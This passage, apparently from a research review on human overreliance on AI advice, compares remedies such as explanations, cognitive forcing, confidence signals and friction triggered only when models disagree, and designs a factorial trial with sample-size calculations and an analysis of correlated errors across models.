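With links present, explanations seemed to help less with right answers and do more harm with wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, adding an explanation undid most of the improvement from links. Sensitivity was no better with both (d′ of 0.10) than with links alone (0.15).

The differences between the two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so they are not firm evidence of a harmful interaction. They do fit the finding that people opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation. The combination could still be the better choice for an AI that makes few mistakes.

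### Adding a pause or a written reply

Several experiments on cognitive forcing added it to another remedy. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, everyone who had a forcing step also saw explanations, so the experiment didn't test forcing without them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues added a written reply to a warning about manipulation and detected no added benefit.

A designer can use these comparisons to decide whether an extra step is worth adding to a particular interface. They don't test for an interaction between the remedies, because no group had the extra step alone. Such a group may be hard to include, since a written reply to a warning makes no sense without the warning.

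*Adjust for Trust* (2025) matched the remedy to how much a person currently trusted the AI. One group saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before a recommendation whenever their trust was below 5 out of 10. Another had to wait ten seconds after seeing a recommendation whenever their trust was above 8. A third group received whichever of these suited their trust at the time, and a fourth received neither.

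The message for people with low trust did not reduce their underreliance. The pause for people with high trust reduced inappropriate reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. The combined version never used both on the same recommendation, so it did not test whether they strengthen each other. It was meant to avoid treating everyone the same, which is sensible when a warning that protects a trusting user may make a wary one reject good advice. Outside an experiment, a chatbot would need a reliable measure of how much its user trusts it, and people's stated trust is only loosely related to what they do.

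## Which combined designs should be tested, and how?

The combinations most worth testing give people both a reason to doubt particular answers and a quick way to check them. A trial would probably need more than 1,000 people to find out whether two remedies strengthen each other, which is more than most experiments on AI advice have had.

The four designs below act on different steps between reading a wrong answer and correcting it. Researchers have already proposed or tested most of their parts. The pairings are new suggestions, although friction that appears only when models disagree is close to existing proposals.

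| Design | Steps it acts on | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in checking, plus a signal for each answer | Doubting, trying to check, finding the mistake | Trained people check the marked answers more often, and find more mistakes in them, than people who have only the signal | The signal helps untrained people just as much, or people check less because they have it |
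| Sources, plus answering first | Trying to check, finding the mistake | People open sources when the AI disagrees with them, then accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones | People rarely open the sources, or use them only to defend their first answer |
| Friction only when independent models disagree | Doubting, trying to check | People correct many of the mistakes they would correct with constant friction, but lose less time and fewer right answers | People accept more wrong answers when no friction appears than people who never see any |
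| A warning that names error-prone content, plus a tool for checking it | Doubting, trying to check, finding the mistake | People correct more mistakes than with the warning or the tool alone | People ignore the tool, or stop checking content that the warning doesn't name |

### Practice in checking, with a signal for each answer

In this design, trainees check a set of answers, each marked with a confidence signal such as 70% or 95%, and see how often the answers at each level are wrong. The set should include a few confident mistakes so that trainees also learn when the signal fails.

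Practice with an AI may teach people something that its displayed confidence doesn't. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) provides a template for this kind of practice. In each of 50 rounds, participants judged whether an AI was right and then found out whether their judgment was correct. The AI was overconfident for one group and underconfident for another. For a third group, it was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. A training course could use the same format with answers that people have to look up.

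The main danger is that people rely on the signal instead of checking the answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches when the interface showed uncertainty about relations within an answer. Showing uncertainty about individual words made people agree with the AI more. A trial therefore has to record what people check as well as their final choice.

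Ibrahim and colleagues recommend both user education and uncertainty signals, but as separate measures. Qazi and colleagues' trial with physicians couldn't test the two together because all its participants were trained.

### Sources, with an answer first

Someone who has already answered a question notices when the AI disagrees and can use a source to settle the disagreement. For example, a paralegal records her view that a judgment still stands. The chatbot then says that a later court overturned it and shows the relevant passage beside its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that a passage shown this way may be easier to inspect than a link.

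Having people answer first and giving them links to sources could each make up for a weakness in the other. Most people don't open links, but they have a reason to when the AI's answer differs from their own. People who answer first often reject correct advice, but a clear source could persuade them to accept it.

The design should reduce both overreliance and underreliance. If people only search the source for reasons to keep their own answer, they will continue to reject correct advice. Reducing overreliance alone would be no improvement on existing forcing designs.

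### Friction only when models disagree

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) proposed "selective frictions", small obstacles that appear only in some situations. For example, users might have to click an extra button to see the model's answer, with a reminder of how their expertise compares with the model's. In a question-answering experiment, people clicked to see the model's answers less often on topics with a friction, and their accuracy hardly changed. But how often they clicked also changed on topics without a friction.

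Disagreement between models could trigger the friction. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) passes one model's answer to a second model and measures the second model's surprise or uncertainty about it. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and maths, this measure indicated mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It can also catch mistakes that the first model makes with complete confidence.

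Comparing two models' answers can't catch a mistake that both make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a second model also fails on half of those 100. At that 87% rate, the two would agree on about 44 of the mistakes and disagree on 56. If they also disagreed on 90 of the 900 right answers, about 56 of their 146 disagreements would involve a chatbot mistake.

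The next table assumes that friction leads people to correct 20% of the wrong answers and reject another 5% of the right ones, roughly as in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment.

| | Friction on every answer | Friction only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with friction | 1,000 | 146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 20 | 11 |
| Right answers lost | 45 | about 5 |

With these numbers, constant friction causes more errors than it corrects. Selective friction corrects about half as many errors, but it interrupts people only a seventh as often and causes few new ones.

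Using more models would catch more mistakes. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so nearly every mistake would produce some disagreement. But weaker models would probably also disagree with many right answers, and the friction would soon appear on almost every answer.

A bigger risk is that when nothing prompts people to question an AI's answer, they take that as a sign the answer is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, then gave a combined verdict. When the separate assessments agreed, showing them made people follow the verdict more often, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. People overrode 25.0% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined verdict.

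When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The paper suggests displaying them only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't reassure people. But someone who uses this design every day may soon learn that the assessments agree whenever they aren't displayed. A trial should therefore compare how often people accept the 44 shared mistakes with and without conflicting assessments displayed for other cases.

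The friction also needs to give people something useful to do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams switched their answers only 45% of the time when two AIs disagreed, even when one of the AIs was right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of three and five AIs. Disagreement within a panel made people less likely to follow its majority, but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate.

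One option is to show the second model's argument. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), arguments against an AI's verdict reduced overreliance when people had to spot deceptive reviews, which they could not directly verify. Where an outside source exists, a link to it would be better because the source could also show that both models are wrong.

### A specific warning beside a checking tool

A chatbot could have shown the lawyers who submitted six invented cases this notice: "This answer cites six court cases. This chatbot sometimes invents citations." A button next to it would look up all six in a legal database, giving people a next step, which the notices in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment lacked.

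This design requires knowing what the system gets wrong and having a reliable reference to check its answers against, so it suits citations, drug doses and product prices better than career advice.

If software can look up the citations, it could do so without anyone pressing a button. A trial should include a group that automatically sees "No such case found" beside an invented citation. If this group does as well as the others, the warning is unnecessary.

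The trial should also include mistakes that the warning doesn't name, such as a real case that the chatbot describes wrongly. A lawyer who sees that all six cases exist may feel reassured and not read them. Selective frictions had a similar side effect on topics where no friction was applied.

### A factorial trial, step by step

A 2×2×2 factorial trial can test training, signals and cognitive forcing together. Each participant has a 50% chance of receiving each remedy, independently of the others. This produces eight groups, ranging from no remedy to all three.

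1. Researchers collect a current chatbot's answers to questions that people can settle in a few minutes with a database. They use the chatbot's own mistakes, because a signal may detect planted ones too easily.
2. Each participant answers 40 questions, and the chatbot is wrong on eight of them. This error rate of 20% is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*.
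3. People in the training groups practise checking answers. The others spend the same time on a lesson about the history of AI.
4. People in the signal groups see an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. People in the forcing groups record their own answer before they see the chatbot's.
5. Everyone can use the database. Software records doubts, attempts to check, successful checks and final choices separately.
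6. Before the trial starts, the researchers publish their analysis plan, including the largest increases in underreliance and time that they would accept.

Researchers should compare how often each group finally accepts the chatbot's right and wrong answers. They should not use the usual judge–advisor design, in which participants answer once before seeing the advice, because that would give the forcing step to all eight groups. A ninth group working without the chatbot would show how often people reach the same answers on their own.

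Doubt is the hardest step to record, because asking people whether they doubt an answer may make them doubt it. Relying on people to volunteer their doubts doesn't work well either. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never flagged one. The warning that led participants to follow the chatbot's suggestions less often produced no matching rise in flags. A better method is to have a random half of participants rate each answer right after reading it. Comparing them with the other half would show whether the rating itself changes what people do.

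Clicks on the database show only that someone tried to check. A check should count as successful only if the person found the entry that settles the question. With these records, researchers could see whether a remedy failed because people had no doubts, didn't look, or looked but didn't find the entry.

### Limits on underreliance and time

Setting limits in advance prevents researchers from calling a remedy successful just because one kind of error fell. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for example, clinicians were right in 50% of cases when an AI's prediction was wrong, compared with 62% when they worked without it. Withholding uncertain predictions raised their accuracy to 55% and lowered false positives from 55% to 41%, but it increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there.

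The right limits depend on what each error costs. If the remedies in the factorial trial lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised rejection of right ones by 5, each person would accept 0.8 fewer wrong answers and reject 1.6 more right ones over 40 questions. At the paralegal's firm, where accepting a wrong answer costs $200 and rejecting a right one costs $40, this would save $160 and lose $64. If the remedies also added 30 seconds per question, the firm would lose about $13 more.

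Limits of 5 points and 30 seconds would be reasonable for this firm. They would be too generous for an organisation where rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, since users would reject two right answers for every mistake prevented.

The whole 95% interval for the increase in underreliance should lie below the limit. Otherwise, a small trial could pass just because its results were too uncertain to reveal any harm.

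### Why interactions need so many people

The trial would need far fewer people to detect the average effect of each remedy than to detect an interaction. Suppose signals reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percentage points among untrained people and by 15 among trained people. The average effect of signals, known as the main effect, is 10 points. The interaction, the difference between 15 and 5, is also 10 points.

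To estimate the main effect, researchers compare the half of the participants who saw signals with the half who didn't. To estimate the interaction, they make that comparison separately for trained and untrained people and subtract one result from the other. Each comparison uses only half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. An interaction as big as the main effect therefore needs four times as many people to detect.

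If the interaction is half as big, the standard error must also be half as large. That multiplies the required number of people by four again, to sixteen times the original number.

The sample size also depends on how much people's scores vary. Each person sees eight wrong answers, and the correlation between any two of their decisions to accept or reject one is assumed to be 0.3. If people accept about half of the wrong answers, then:

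> Variance of a person's score = (0.25 ÷ 8) × (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.097

Here 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no decision that goes each way half the time. The second bracket accounts for some people being generally more trusting than others, which makes eight decisions by one person less informative than eight by different people.

> People needed for a main effect = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.097 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 304

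The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real), and the 0.10 to the effect of 10 points. A small correction for estimating the variance raises the total to 308.

| What the trial should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| A main effect of 10 points | About 310 |
| An interaction of 10 points between two remedies | About 1,230 |
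| An interaction of 5 points between two remedies | About 4,900 |

The factorial design can estimate the main effects of all three remedies with the same 310 participants, whereas three separate trials would need about 920. But detecting a 10-point interaction among all three remedies would take about 4,900 people, so the researchers would do better to choose one pair in advance to test for an interaction, such as training and signals.

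The larger sample would also help in checking the limit on underreliance. If people reject about 20% of right answers and their decisions are again correlated at 0.3, a trial with 308 people would estimate the change to within about 5 points. It would therefore often fail to show that a remedy stayed below a 5-point limit, even if the remedy caused no extra underreliance. With 1,232 people, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points.

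*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows why a smaller trial provides little evidence about interactions. With 240 participants, it had 80% power to detect a main effect of 3.7 points on accuracy. By the reasoning above, it could reliably detect only an interaction of about 7.4 points or more. Showing the separate assessments raised accuracy by 1.4 points without explanations and by 3.0 with them, an interaction of 1.6 points. This interaction wasn't significant, but that is only weak evidence that the two features don't affect each other.

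Asking each person more questions would only slightly reduce the number of participants needed. Increasing the number of wrong answers per person from eight to 16 would reduce the number of participants by only about 11%, and everyone would have to answer 80 questions. Reducing it from eight to four would require about 23% more participants but halve the length of each session, which may be worthwhile if people get tired.

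The researchers should also draw each person's questions from a pool of several hundred. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, accuracy differed far more between cars than between participants. If everyone in the factorial trial saw the same eight mistakes, the result might depend on which eight were chosen.

### What a single session misses

A trial with 1,230 people could still give misleading results if it lasted only an hour. Computer security research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people stop responding to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance can slow this. The effect of selective friction may wear off more slowly than that of constant friction because people see it less often. Researchers could test this by comparing the two in the first and eighth weeks of ordinary work.

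A longer trial would also allow a more realistic error rate. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a person has to read about 400 answers to see eight mistakes, which takes eight working weeks at ten answers a day. Someone who has seen dozens of right answers in a row may be much less alert than a participant who sees a mistake every few minutes.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better systems make more convincing mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the same people mistakes from an older and a newer model, matched by subject, and comparing how many they catch from each.

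Researchers should also test what people have learned by removing the support in stages. In the ninth week, they could remove the signals and the forcing step but leave the chatbot. People would keep checking if they had learned to do so, but would probably stop if they had only been following the prompts. In the tenth week, researchers could remove the chatbot as well. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI may weaken people's own skills. Testing people without the chatbot would show whether any remedy prevents this, provided they were compared with similar people who had worked without one all along.

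Participants' stake in the task may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The other four studies all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Those experts also knew more about the tasks, so it isn't clear that the stakes made the difference.

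The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A workplace trial could separate the effect of accountability from that of expertise by telling a randomly chosen half of the staff that a colleague will review their decisions.

### Remedies that miss the same mistakes

Combining remedies helps most when they miss different mistakes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain this with ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but if they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, as often as one layer alone.

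The original argument concerned methods for making AI systems safe, but its arithmetic also applies to training, signals and friction. Suppose each of these three misses half of a chatbot's mistakes.

| Which mistakes the three remedies miss | Mistakes that get past all three |
|---|---|
| Each misses a random half, independently of the others | 12.5% |
| Each misses 80% of subtle mistakes and 20% of obvious ones, with both kinds equally common | 26% |
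| All three miss exactly the same half | 50% |

The middle row seems the most realistic, because a mistake that is hard for one model to detect is often hard for others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that level, an average of three models is only about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Combining models from different companies, as in the physicians' traffic light, may therefore offer less protection than it appears to.

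Asking one model repeatedly may be no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered hard science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those consistent cases. In a smaller check, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

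*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that is still true of newer systems, friction triggered by disagreement between models will catch a smaller share of their mistakes as models improve, even as the total number of mistakes falls.

Users can also make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people responded sensibly to an AI's confidence scores, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

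The factorial trial could measure this overlap. For each of the chatbot's mistakes, researchers would record whether the signal marked it, whether a second model gave a different answer, and how often trained people caught it without help from either. If all three missed the same mistakes, improving the signal or lengthening the training might achieve little.

Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable layer can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different cases from the other layers. For an invented court case, that layer is probably the legal database, because it doesn't depend on whether any model rates the case as plausible or on how much the lawyer knows.
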